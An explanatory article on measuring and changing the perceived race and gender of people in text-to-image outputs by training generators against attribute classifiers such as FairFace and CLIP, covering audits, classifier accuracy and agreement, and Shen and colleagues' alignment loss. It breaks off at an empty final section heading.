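# Using classifiers of perceived race and gender as optimization targets

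## Why developers try to change who appears in generated images

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written prompt into pictures. If the prompt describes a person only by their job, the generator's training determines the apparent gender, race and age of the people it tends to show. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open generator, 10,000 times for a close-up photo of a doctor. About 90% of the pictures showed men, and the researchers' classifier labelled about 62% of the faces White, so at least about half of the pictures must show white men.

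Several research groups have tried to change such results by further training the generator using feedback from an attribute classifier, a second model that takes an image and returns a probability for each race or gender category. They train the generator until the classifier's counts are close to a target mix, which is the share of each category the developer wants, such as half women and half men.

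*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later model in the same family. The model generated 16 faces for each of 200 occupations, and FairFace, a standard face classifier, labelled 56.6% of the faces White, 23.8% Latino, 10.4% Asian, 5.7% Indian and 3.4% Black. Of the 16 structural engineers, it labelled eleven White, three Latino, one Asian, one Indian and none Black.

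### How skewed the pictures are

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. Men appeared in 76.4% of the 8,000 images and in at least 97% of the pictures of programmers. Women hold 48% of scientific jobs in the United States but made up only 1% to 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the version. Even in ten occupations that Gupta and Brown count as historically female, such as librarian and social worker, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Later versions did not steadily improve. The share of men rose from 77% in the oldest version to 81% in Stable Diffusion XL, then fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while the share of White faces rose from 57% to 62%.

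Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect who appears. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney, a commercial generator, produced a man in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the work instead.

The direction of the skew varies more than these figures suggest. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators on four prompts that mentioned no occupation, such as "a person, photorealistic". Both returned White faces about 96% of the time, but one produced mostly men and the other almost only women. A small change in wording could also reverse the gender skew within one model. GPT Image 1.5 produced men for 99% of the "human being" prompts and women for 72.5% of the "someone" prompts. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found a similar spread between models on 151 occupations.

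| Audit | Generator | Prompts | Men | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | Stable Diffusion XL | 20 occupations | 81% | 61% |
| Gupta and Brown | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 20 occupations | 70% | 62% |
| Klassert and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 151 occupations, in English | under half | 87% |
| Klassert and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | 151 occupations, in English | about half | 43% |
| Balestri | GPT Image 1.5 | "a person" and three variants | 71% | 97% |
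| Balestri | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | "a person" and three variants | 6% | 96% |

The rows are only loosely comparable because the audits used different prompts, classifiers and category lists. Klassert and colleagues, for instance, sorted every face into one of four groups, none of which was Latino.

All of these numbers come from classifiers, but people labelling images by hand also found a skew, which suggests that the classifiers don't produce it. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, had two annotators label 500 pictures from GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4, made from prompts that a software engineering teacher might write. Most pictures of one person showed a light-skinned man. Pictures of groups were much more varied, so these generators can produce a wider range of people but usually don't when the picture shows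 only one person.

Whether a generator exaggerates real disparities depends on what its output is compared with. Gupta and Brown found that all four versions underrepresented women relative to American workforce figures, by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. Klassert and colleagues made the same comparison with German employment statistics and found no such exaggeration; in technical jobs, most of their generators showed a smaller majority of men than the real workforce has. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compare output with census data but expressly decline to say what an unbiased generator would produce. Developers who train against a classifier have to decide this, because the training needs a target.

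### Why the skew worries people

One reason is the possible effect on viewers. Mucher and colleagues imagine a schoolchild who asks an approved classroom tool for "a lawyer" six times and gets a white man each time. A preregistered survey experiment gives the concern some support. AlDahoul and colleagues showed people sets of generated faces and measured the viewers' racial and gender biases. Inclusive sets lowered the measured bias and non-inclusive sets raised it, and they found no evidence that labelling the pictures as AI-generated made a difference. A single experiment can't settle how large or lasting the effect is outside a survey, but so many people use these models that even a small effect deserves attention. Stable Diffusion had more than ten million users as early as 2022, according to *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023).

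Balancing the photographs a generator learns from may not be enough to balance the images it produces. AlDahoul and colleagues labelled 88,714 images from LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion XL, and found men and women in equal numbers. Yet when given the prompt "a photo of a person", the generator produced men 65% of the time. White faces, by contrast, were less common in the generated images than in the sample, at 47% against 63%. The comparison is rough because the sample is tiny beside the full collection, but it suggests that the output does not simply reproduce the mix in the data. Developers therefore have a reason to work on the output directly.

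### From noise to picture to reward

Stable Diffusion, like many other current generators, is a diffusion model. During its original training, a program takes a real image and mixes random noise into it, a little or a lot. In the variant that Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses, the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

where x_0 is the image, x_1 is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). A neural network receives the mixture together with a text description and learns to estimate the direction that leads from the image to the noise. Generation runs this backwards. The program starts at t = 1 with fresh random noise, asks the network for the direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. After a few dozen steps (28 in the tests by Onoda and colleagues) what remains is a picture that fits the prompt. In practice all this happens on a compressed version of the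 image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

The same prompt with different starting noise yields a different person. For a given prompt, the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, determine the probability of each kind of outcome, such as a woman's face or a man's. To change who appears, developers have to change those probabilities.

Fine-tuning changes who appears in generated images by briefly training a finished model further with a new objective, which shifts its weights slightly. Developers do this training once, and people then use the generator exactly as before, without adding to their prompts or filtering the results.

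The attribute classifier supplies the numbers for the new objective. For a generated face, it might return 0.9 for "woman" and 0.1 for "man". A formula turns these outputs into a reward, which training pushes the generator to increase, or a loss, which training pushes it to decrease. Shen and colleagues introduced a loss for diffusion models that compares the classifier's probabilities for a batch of images with any target mix the developer chooses. In one experiment, they aimed for 75% young and 25% old faces while balancing gender and race.

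### Perceived and self-identified categories

The classifier predicts perceived race and gender, the categories an observer assigns from appearance. Self-identified race and gender are the categories people claim for themselves. The two can differ for a real person in a photograph, and one could in principle ask that person how they identify.

A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so there is no one to ask how they identify and no identity that a label could get right or wrong. We can only measure how an observer, human or machine, would categorise the face. Mucher and colleagues point out that people in different parts of the world understand and assign racial categories differently. A generated face that looks Latino to one viewer may look White to another without either viewer being wrong.

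The list of categories also limits the measurement. Onoda and colleagues use five races and two genders, so Middle Eastern, Indigenous, multiracial and non-binary people have no category in either the measurement or the training.

### Balance belongs to a set of images

Balance can only be judged across a collection of pictures, not from one picture of one woman, so the reward is harder to design than it looks.

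Suppose a generator produces women with probability p and men otherwise, and suppose a flawless classifier gives every woman a "woman" score of 1 and every man a score of 0. A developer who thinks there are too few women uses that score as the reward. The average reward is then

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

and any training that raises the average reward raises p. If the generator starts at 30% women, it will pass 50% without slowing down, because nothing in the reward marks 50% as special. The best possible generator by this measure produces only women.

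Adding the "man" score to the reward does not help, because the "man" and "woman" scores sum to one for every image. Every image then earns the same reward, so training has no signal for changing the generator. Onoda and colleagues observed this when they scored each image separately for both genders and the generator's weights did not change.

They also ran a toy experiment without images, in which a simple model chose among nine clusters of points and initially picked some much more often than others. Rewarding the model for choosing one cluster concentrated nearly all the probability on it. When the reward instead measured how well a whole sample covered the nine clusters, the probability spread almost evenly, and the rarest cluster rose from 1% to 11%.

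The reward for an image therefore has to depend on the other images in its group. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates a group of images for one prompt, labels them with a classifier, and rewards images in scarce categories while penalising those in overrepresented ones. If a group of 16 has twelve images of men and four of women, each image of a woman gets a positive reward and each image of a man gets a negative one. If there are eight of each, all the rewards are zero.

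To judge the result, one needs a measure that also applies to a set. Onoda and colleagues use the Fairness Score:

F = 1 − (Σ |p_d − 1/D|) / (2 · (1 − 1/D))

Here D is the number of categories and p_d is the share of images in category d. The sum measures how far the shares are from equal, and the divisor scales the result so that F is 1 when all categories are equally frequent and 0 when every image falls in the same one. The group of twelve men and four women has shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Each is 0.25 away from one half, so the sum is 0.5. The divisor is 1, so F = 0.5. For the five race shares of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium given earlier, the distances from 0.2 add up to 0.809 and the divisor is 1.6, so F = 0.494.

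The formula treats an equal mix as the ideal, which people dispute. It also pools all prompts, so a generator that made every nurse a woman and every pilot a man would score a perfect 1 on gender over equal numbers of nurses and pilots. Users can also learn little from a pooled score about the few images they see at once. Only 9% of the 16-image batches from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contained all five race labels, compared with the 86% expected from a generator equally likely to produce each label.

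### The classifier as a stand-in

A Fairness Score depends on the classifier used to compute it. Onoda and colleagues scored the same Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium images for race in three ways. The score was 0.494 with FairFace, 0.423 with CLIP (a model that measures how well an image matches a text), and 0.286 with a vision-language model that answered yes-or-no questions about each face. Developers care about the range of people that viewers perceive, which none of these scores quite measures.

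In an audit, this kind of disagreement makes the result uncertain. In training, it can also affect what the generator learns to produce, because training reinforces any change in the weights that raises the reward. The generator can learn to produce more faces that viewers would also call Black or Asian, or it can learn to add some detail that shifts the classifier's probabilities without changing how viewers perceive the people shown. The reward is equally high either way, so the training doesn't favour the first outcome. Researchers call the second outcome reward over-optimization, in which the training score rises without a matching rise in what it was supposed to measure.

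Chen and colleagues name this as a risk of their own method, as do Onoda and colleagues. The usual safeguard is a held-out evaluator, a classifier or human rater that judges the results but was not used in training. Onoda and colleagues trained on CLIP's scores and used FairFace and the vision-language model only for evaluation. They left testing with human viewers to future work.

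## How classifiers label perceived race and gender

A count of perceived race or gender depends on the attribute classifier, the software that usually has to find the face first, and how researchers match the classifier's categories to their own.

### From picture to label

Among other prompts, Onoda and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for the face of an underwriter. To label a resulting picture with FairFace, their program first runs a face detector, a separate neural network that finds regions likely to contain a face and gives each a confidence score. The program ignores regions that score below 0.30, picks the largest remaining face and crops the picture around it with a margin of 20%. The researchers chose this detector because others had missed many faces in the generated portraits.

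The crop then goes through the FairFace classifier, a network that computes a score z for each category. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p_c is the probability of category c, and the sum runs over all categories. The category with the highest probability becomes the label. For combined categories such as "Black woman", the program multiplies the two probabilities, so a face with 0.6 for Black and 0.9 for woman scores 0.54.

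FairFace has seven race categories, but Onoda and colleagues use five. They add the East Asian and Southeast Asian probabilities together, drop the Middle Eastern probability and rescale the rest to sum to one. Suppose FairFace gives a face 0.45 for Middle Eastern, 0.30 for White, 0.15 for Latino and 0.10 for Indian. Dropping Middle Eastern leaves a total of 0.55, so rescaling raises White to 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.545. The face is then counted as White, although FairFace gave Middle Eastern the highest probability.

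The FairFace count excludes pictures in which the detector finds no face. These made up 4.4% of the pictures from the original generator. They outnumbered the pictures FairFace labelled Black, which were only 3.4% of the remaining faces. After training, the proportion with no detected face fell to 1.4% with the method that Onoda and colleagues propose and rose to 10.7% with a simpler one that scored each image separately. Chen and colleagues likewise filter out hidden or partial faces instead of classifying them.

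Face detection is harder during training. To save computing time, Onoda and colleagues stop generating each training picture after 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 28, and a detector may find no face in such a rough image. They therefore skip detection and use CLIP to score the whole picture. Every picture then gets a score, but clothing, lighting and background can affect it as well as the face.

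### Where FairFace's labels come from

FairFace was partly a response to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial gender classifiers on official portraits of politicians, which they grouped by skin colour. This audit and a follow-up found that commercial classifiers worked better on men than on women, and better on lighter faces than on darker ones.

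A year later, in *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) traced much of the problem to the training photographs. They trained the same type of network on several face datasets and tested the results on new photographs. After training on LFWA+, a mostly White collection from newspapers, the network correctly labelled the gender of 94% of the men but only 62% of the women, and 43% of the Black women. After training on the FairFace dataset, it correctly labelled 96% of the men, 95% of the women and 92% of the Black women. FairFace's much larger size was not the main reason for the improvement, since the network still reached about 92% for women and 93% for men when trained on only 9,000 of its images.

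Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 108,501 faces, mostly from photographs on Flickr. They first had 7,125 randomly chosen faces labelled and used the labels to estimate the demographic makeup of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many photographs they collected from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped collecting from the United States and Europe.

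Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's race categories. They treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, although many others treat it as an ethnicity. They added Middle Eastern and split Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders after finding very few examples. The final categories were White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They considered using skin colour instead, but it changes with the lighting, and in their measurements it could not separate East Asian faces from White ones. The dataset labels gender as male or female, as *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) also notes.

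The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers judged each face, and if at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the picture if the new workers didn't agree either. The researchers then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same pictures, and rechecked by hand every face where the model's output differed from the label.

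Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify, so a FairFace label records the majority judgment of a few online workers. Such labels suit generated faces, which have no self-identified race or gender. But the procedure discards the faces the workers disagreed about most, so accuracy on FairFace images probably overstates how well a classifier handles ambiguous faces.

### Turning CLIP into a classifier

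OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with captions, not on race or gender labels. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the picture and text match. To use CLIP as a classifier, developers write a description of each category and check which one CLIP matches most closely to the picture.

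A single description would make the result depend heavily on its wording. Onoda and colleagues wrote six or eight for each race, such as "a portrait of a Hispanic face" and "a photo of a Latin American person". CLIP converts each description into numbers, and averaging them gives one prototype per category. The probability of category d is then

p_d = exp(γ · s_d) / Σ_j exp(γ · s_j)

where s_d is the similarity between the picture and the prototype, and γ is a scaling factor that CLIP learned during its own training. The scaling matters because the similarities lie close together. With γ at 100, for example, a face with a similarity of 0.25 to the Latino prototype and 0.24 to the White one would get 2.7 times as much probability for Latino. For gender, Onoda and colleagues used only two descriptions, "A photo of a male" and "A photo of a female".

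The descriptions effectively define the categories. The ones for White include "a photo of a European person" and mention light skin, and one for Black mentions dark skin. A developer who worded them differently would get a somewhat different classifier without retraining.

The program asks the third evaluator, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, a separate question for each of five races, such as whether the person appears Latino. It scores each race by comparing the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The five scores need not add up to one, so a face can score highly for both White and Latino. The race with the highest score becomes the label.

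### How accurate the labels are

A classifier's accuracy is how often it agrees with labels that people assigned, so it depends on the test pictures and on who labeled them. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the FairFace classifier on about 21,000 faces from tweets, news outlets and pictures of protests. The classifier matched the human label 95.7% of the time for gender and 81.5% for race.

The overall accuracy for race is high partly because most of the test faces were White. The classifier correctly labelled 92.8% of White faces and 81.5% of Black faces, but only 61.1% of Indian, 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino faces. Merging the two Asian categories removes many of the Southeast Asian errors and gives a combined accuracy of 88.3%.

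Onoda and colleagues tested their CLIP classifier on FairFace validation images, which Kärkkäinen and Joo had set aside from training. They used 250 images per race to choose the descriptions and 500 others per race for the test. CLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.767. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category, so rare and common categories count equally. The FairFace classifier scored 0.805, but only on images in which the detector found a face. Counting the other 155 images as errors lowers its score to 0.755, slightly below CLIP's.

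CLIP's errors are very uneven across races. It recognised only 258 of the 500 White faces as White and labelled 212 of them Latino, while its accuracy on the other four races averages about 83%. Onoda and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino counts alone. But they use its scores for those categories in the reward, and such errors can distort the racial mix that the generator learns.

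Photographs are also only a stand-in for generated faces. Chen and colleagues built SpaFreq, a classifier for generated pictures. It starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and gives it both the ordinary picture and a greyscale version that a mathematical filter has separated into coarse shapes and fine edges. The classifier learns how much weight to give each version, and separate copies predict gender, age and race.

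The classifier's training set contains 119,698 images. More than 90,000 are photographs from FairFace and an older dataset called UTKFace, about 2,000 are portraits that the researchers collected, and about 20,000 come from eight image generators. Three AI models that can interpret pictures voted on the labels, and many labels come from those votes alone. If the vote was not clear enough, two people reviewed the picture, and a third settled any disagreement.

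Chen and colleagues tested the result on 518 generated pictures that they labelled by hand. A classifier trained only on FairFace scored 87% on gender and 85% on race, while SpaFreq with the full training set scored 98% and 92%. The generated pictures can't be credited with the whole gain, because the full set also added UTKFace, the new portraits and revised labels. The original FairFace classifier had also learned from FairFace, but it scored higher than the classifier trained only on FairFace, at 92% on gender and 91% on race. SpaFreq labelled race correctly in only seven more of the 518 pictures than the original did. Its advantage was clearer in getting gender, age and race all right for the same face, which it did for 90% of the pictures, compared with 78% for the original FairFace classifier.

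The test was also fairly easy for SpaFreq. The pictures came from eight generators, apparently the same eight that supplied its training images, so SpaFreq might make more errors on pictures from a new generator. Chen and colleagues also merged Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one category, "Others", because their annotators had agreed least about these two groups and classifiers did much worse when the groups were separate. A classifier can therefore confuse the two groups without lowering its score, but it can't help a developer who wants a generator to show both.

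*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) reports a larger comparison with human judgment, for gender alone. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the gender of about 9,000 faces from each of two older generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. CLIP was right 98.7% of the time on photographs from CelebA-HQ, a celebrity dataset, and four other gender classifiers averaged between 86% and 97%. Teo and colleagues found that accuracy on such photographs predicted accuracy on the generated faces well. That seems to conflict with the poor score of Chen and colleagues' FairFace-only classifier. However, the two older generators were trained on CelebA-HQ, so their faces probably resembled the test photographs more closely than the output of the eight newer generators resembles FairFace's Flickr pictures. Even errors of one or two per cent can bias the measured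 gender mix.

| Classifier | Test pictures | Gender | Race | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Photographs from tweets, news and protests | 95.7% | 81.5% | Kärkkäinen and Joo |
| FairFace | FairFace validation photographs | – | 80.5% (balanced) | Onoda and colleagues |
| CLIP | FairFace validation photographs | – | 76.7% (balanced) | Onoda and colleagues |
| CLIP | CelebA-HQ photographs | 98.7% | – | Teo and colleagues |
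| FairFace | 518 generated faces | 92.1% | 90.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Trained only on FairFace | 518 generated faces | 87.2% | 84.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| SpaFreq, full training set | 518 generated faces | 97.9% | 92.3% | Chen and colleagues |

The race column mixes different category lists, so a higher number in one row does not always mean a better classifier.

### How often classifiers agree

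Newly generated images have no human labels, so researchers can't compute a classifier's accuracy on them, but they can check whether different classifiers give the same face the same label. Raw agreement is misleading, though, if one category is very common. Suppose two classifiers each independently label a random 80% of faces White and the rest non-White. Both labels will be White for 64% of faces and non-White for 4%, so the classifiers will agree on 68% by chance.

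Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the classifiers always agree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance. If the two classifiers in the example agreed on 80% of the faces, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

Onoda and colleagues compared FairFace, CLIP and the vision-language model in pairs on faces generated by the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For race, kappa was between 0.37 and 0.45, so the classifiers agreed more than chance would predict but still often disagreed.

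The classifiers disagreed most about faces that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. All three agreed on only 14% to 26% of these faces, compared with 53% to 80% of those FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, depending on the category and on whether the pictures came from the original generator or the retrained one. FairFace labelled 23.8% of the original generator's faces Latino, making this the second-largest group, so a large part of the apparent diversity depends on a label that the other classifiers usually do not assign.

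After training, kappa for race rose to between 0.49 and 0.56. Onoda and colleagues take this as a sign that training on CLIP's scores did not make the classifiers disagree more. The rise is reassuring, but kappa also depends on the mix of faces. Training spread the race labels more evenly across categories, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and can raise kappa even if the classifiers agree no more often than before.

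Classifiers disagree less about gender than about race. On faces from FLUX.1-dev, another generator, CLIP and FairFace assigned the same gender about 98% of the time. Agreement was lower on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The original model's gender Fairness Score was 0.986 using CLIP's labels, an almost even split, but 0.823 using FairFace's, a split of about 59 to 41. Even allowing for pictures in which the detector found no face, the two classifiers must have disagreed about gender in at least one picture in twenty.

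### Whether the labels measure what developers mean

Agreement between classifiers doesn't establish that they measure what developers care about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts the idea of a construct from the social sciences. A construct, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, is something people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. The race that viewers would perceive in a generated face can be treated as a construct, with the classifier's output as the measurement.

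Construct reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs, including at different times. Construct validity means that the measurement is meaningful and useful as a measure of the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) attributes unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic errors.

A classifier with fixed weights is reliable in the simplest sense, because it gives the same image the same label every time. If CLIP were run again on the same 500 White faces, it would again label 212 of them Latino. Repeating the test would therefore never reveal the mistake, and averaging over more pictures wouldn't remove it. A stricter test of reliability would change the crop or lighting slightly and check whether the label stays the same.

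Studies with human raters usually treat agreement between raters as a form of reliability. Jacobs and Wallach leave it out of their scheme because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. A comparison between FairFace and CLIP fits better under what they call convergent validity, the extent to which a measurement correlates with others of the same construct. They require researchers to have validated those other measurements first. Otherwise, they warn, the comparison can give "a false sense of security", because two measurements with the same flaw may agree.

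Onoda and colleagues used FairFace as a held-out evaluator, but they chose CLIP's descriptions using images with FairFace labels. Both classifiers therefore depend on the same annotators' idea of what a Latino or an Indian face looks like. An improvement under both is better evidence than an improvement under CLIP alone, but the two results are not fully independent. The vision-language model, which is a more independent check, also showed the improvement.

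A measurement has content validity if it captures the whole construct and nothing irrelevant. A list of five races without a Middle Eastern category doesn't capture the whole construct for a developer who wants to know whether Middle Eastern faces appear. A measurement has discriminant validity if it doesn't accidentally pick up something else. If CLIP's Latino score rose with warmer lighting or a certain kind of clothing, its counts would partly measure those things, which is a real possibility when it scores the whole picture. High accuracy on ordinary photographs can't rule this out, because such details may correlate with perceived race in those photographs.

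Human viewers disagree about perceived race, which limits what can be learned by comparing classifiers with them, as Chen and colleagues did with their 518 pictures. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, cite research showing that observers' own racial identity affects how they classify others, and that observers agree less about faces that are neither White nor Black. Poor software alone therefore can't explain the disagreement over Latino faces. Chen and colleagues' annotators had the same difficulty, and so would a classifier that copied its annotators perfectly.

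Khan and Fu also tested whether racial categories mean the same thing across datasets. They trained a separate classifier on each of four face datasets that use the categories White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, sometimes under slightly different names. They reasoned that each classifier would learn the unwritten rules by which that dataset's annotators assigned races. They then had all four classifiers label the same faces. The rules differed substantially between datasets, and some categories were much less consistent than others.

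Datasets can differ in how they label race, and one reason is that the categories mix geography with appearance. Khan and Fu note that people from north-east India belong in the South Asian category by geography but may have features more common in East Asia. An annotator who goes by appearance would probably label some of them East Asian. In a separate test with faces from particular ethnic groups, they found that classifiers excluded some groups from the racial category that a literal reading would assign them to. Each category also covers hundreds of millions of people or more, while a dataset represents it with tens of thousands of faces at most, so two datasets could differ even if their annotators followed identical rules.

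Developers can avoid disputed labels by using only faces on which all classifiers agree. Onoda and colleagues recomputed their results on such faces and still found a large improvement, so the gain did not come only from disputed labels. But Khan and Fu argue that very high agreement can be a warning sign, because classifiers may agree most readily about people who match a stereotype. Among people whom annotators had labelled White, Khan and Fu's classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond.

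## Training a generator by gradients through the classifier

Because the classifier is a neural network, a program can calculate how the classifier's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The list of these values is called a gradient. For a face that scores 0.2 for "woman", the gradient shows which small changes to the picture would raise the score. The program can continue the calculation back through the generator's denoising steps to its weights, then adjust the weights so that the same prompt and starting noise produce a picture with a higher score.

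Shen and colleagues introduced this way of controlling perceived gender and race in diffusion models. Other groups were developing gradient-based fine-tuning for other goals at about the same time.

A developer can also use a classifier without its gradient. He, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 100 pictures of people, counted the men and women, steered the generator away from the overrepresented group and counted again. One adjustment reduced the share of men from 74% to 48%. Unlike these counts, a gradient shows how to change an individual picture.

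### Giving each face a target category

In each round of training, the generator makes a batch of pictures from one prompt. The program crops the largest face in each picture and classifies it, keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

Many different changes to the batch would produce an even split, and Shen and colleagues want the smallest one. Their program draws a category at random for each picture, in the proportions of the target mix. For a 50/50 gender target, this amounts to tossing a coin for each picture. The program then matches the drawn categories to the pictures in the way that requires the least total change:

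σ* = argmin_σ Σ_i |p_i − u_σ(i)|

Here p_i is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives picture i. Each u is a drawn category, written as a list with a 1 for that category and a 0 for the others. A matching σ gives picture i the drawn category numbered σ(i), the bars measure the distance between two lists, and σ* is the matching with the smallest sum. Finding σ* is an optimal transport problem. The result from a single set of draws would depend on luck, so the program averages over all possible draws or a sample of them. The average gives the probability that picture i should belong to each category.

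Suppose the classifier gives the four faces in a batch "woman" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Assigning the "woman" coin tosses to the faces with the highest probabilities always requires the least change. The first face should therefore be a woman whenever at least one of the four tosses comes up "woman", which happens 15 times in 16. The second face needs at least two such tosses (11 in 16), the third at least three (5 in 16) and the fourth all four (1 in 16).

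| Classifier's "woman" probability | Chance that it should be a woman | Target | Confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | woman | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | woman | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | man | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | man | 0.94 |

The target y_i is the more probable category for picture i, and the confidence c_i is that category's probability. The distributional alignment loss then penalises each face for its distance from its target:

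L_align = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[c_i ≥ C] · L_CE(h(x_i), y_i)

N is the number of pictures, x_i is picture i, and h is the classifier, so h(x_i) is the list of probabilities p_i. C is a confidence threshold, and 1[c_i ≥ C] equals 1 if the confidence c_i is at least C and 0 otherwise. L_CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target category. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

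With a threshold of 0.8, only the first and fourth faces count toward the loss. Both already match their targets, so the loss is 0.04 and training doesn't push any face into another category. With a threshold of 0.6, all four faces count. The second face has the target "woman" but a probability of only 0.2, so it contributes most of the loss, which rises to 0.47. Training then pushes that face toward "woman".

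The higher threshold seems too cautious here only because the batch is so small. Shen and colleagues used it for gender with batches of 24. If every picture contains a face, the same calculation gives the target "woman" to the ten faces with the highest "woman" scores, "man" to the ten with the lowest, and no target to the middle four. In a batch with only four women, training would push six more faces toward "woman". In a batch with 10 to 14 women, it would push none into the other category. With more than 14 women, it would push some faces toward "man", which a reward for "woman" scores alone would not do.

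The researchers could instead have required every batch to be exactly half women, but even a perfectly balanced generator produces exactly two women in four pictures only three times in eight. In the example, a slight change to the second or third picture could also easily swap the two faces' ranks. Averaging over random draws gives such borderline faces low confidence, so the threshold excludes them.

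### Keeping the rest of the picture

The alignment loss depends only on how the classifier labels the face. It does not stop the generator from dropping the occupation from the image, changing the whole scene or distorting the face, so Shen and colleagues add two more losses.

The first preserves content. A frozen copy of the original generator makes a second picture, o_i, from the same prompt and starting noise, and the loss measures how far the new picture has moved from it:

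L_img = (1/N) · Σ_i [(1 − cos(CLIP(x_i), CLIP(o_i))) + (1 − cos(DINO(x_i), DINO(o_i)))]

Like CLIP, DINO turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers use both models because DINO, unlike CLIP, was trained on pictures without captions.

Some pictures have to change, so the weight on this loss is lower for them. In the gender experiment, the weight was 8 for a picture whose original face already matched its target. For a picture that needed to change, it was 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face.

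The second loss, L_face, keeps faces realistic. The alignment loss can alter a face substantially, and a classifier may still label a badly drawn face with confidence. The program therefore looks for the most similar real face in a photograph collection, either CelebA or FairFace, and penalises the remaining difference. The total is

L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

where each λ is a weight. If the detector finds no face, only the content loss applies. In principle, the generator could then escape the alignment loss by hiding faces, although the content loss discourages this.

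### Why the exact gradient explodes

To reduce the total loss, the program has to work out how each weight affects the finished picture. Generation uses the same network about twenty times in a row, so each weight acts on the picture about twenty times. Shen and colleagues write the combined effect as

dz_0/dθ = − Σ_t A_t · B_t · ∂ε_t/∂θ

Here z_0 is the finished picture in compressed form, θ is the network's weights, and ε_t is the network's estimate of the noise at step t. The term ∂ε_t/∂θ is the direct effect of the weights on that estimate. A_t is a fixed number that reflects how strongly the estimate affects the finished picture.

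B_t makes the earliest steps, when the picture is still almost pure noise, dominate the sum. It also makes the gradient vary greatly from one run to the next. This happens because a change at one step alters the input to every later step, and each step multiplies the effect by another factor. If every step enlarged the effect by 30%, twenty steps would enlarge it 190-fold.

In a simple test, the researchers tried to make the generator reproduce one fixed picture. With the exact gradient, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds.

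Their solution, the adjusted gradient, replaces B_t with the identity matrix, which multiplies everything by one, and sets A_t to 1:

(dz_0/dθ)_adjusted = − Σ_t ∂ε_t/∂θ

The program now treats the half-finished picture at each step as a fixed input and ignores how earlier steps produced it. Each step still contributes its direct effect, with equal weight. In the same test, replacing B_t was enough to make the loss fall, and setting A_t to 1 made training more stable.

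The adjusted gradient is no longer the true gradient of the loss, so following it is not guaranteed to reduce the loss. The argument for using it is that it worked in the experiments. Training also takes a lot of computation, with each main run lasting about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) points out that the developer also needs more access to the model than the ability to request pictures, which rules out generators that companies offer only as a service.

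### What the experiments found

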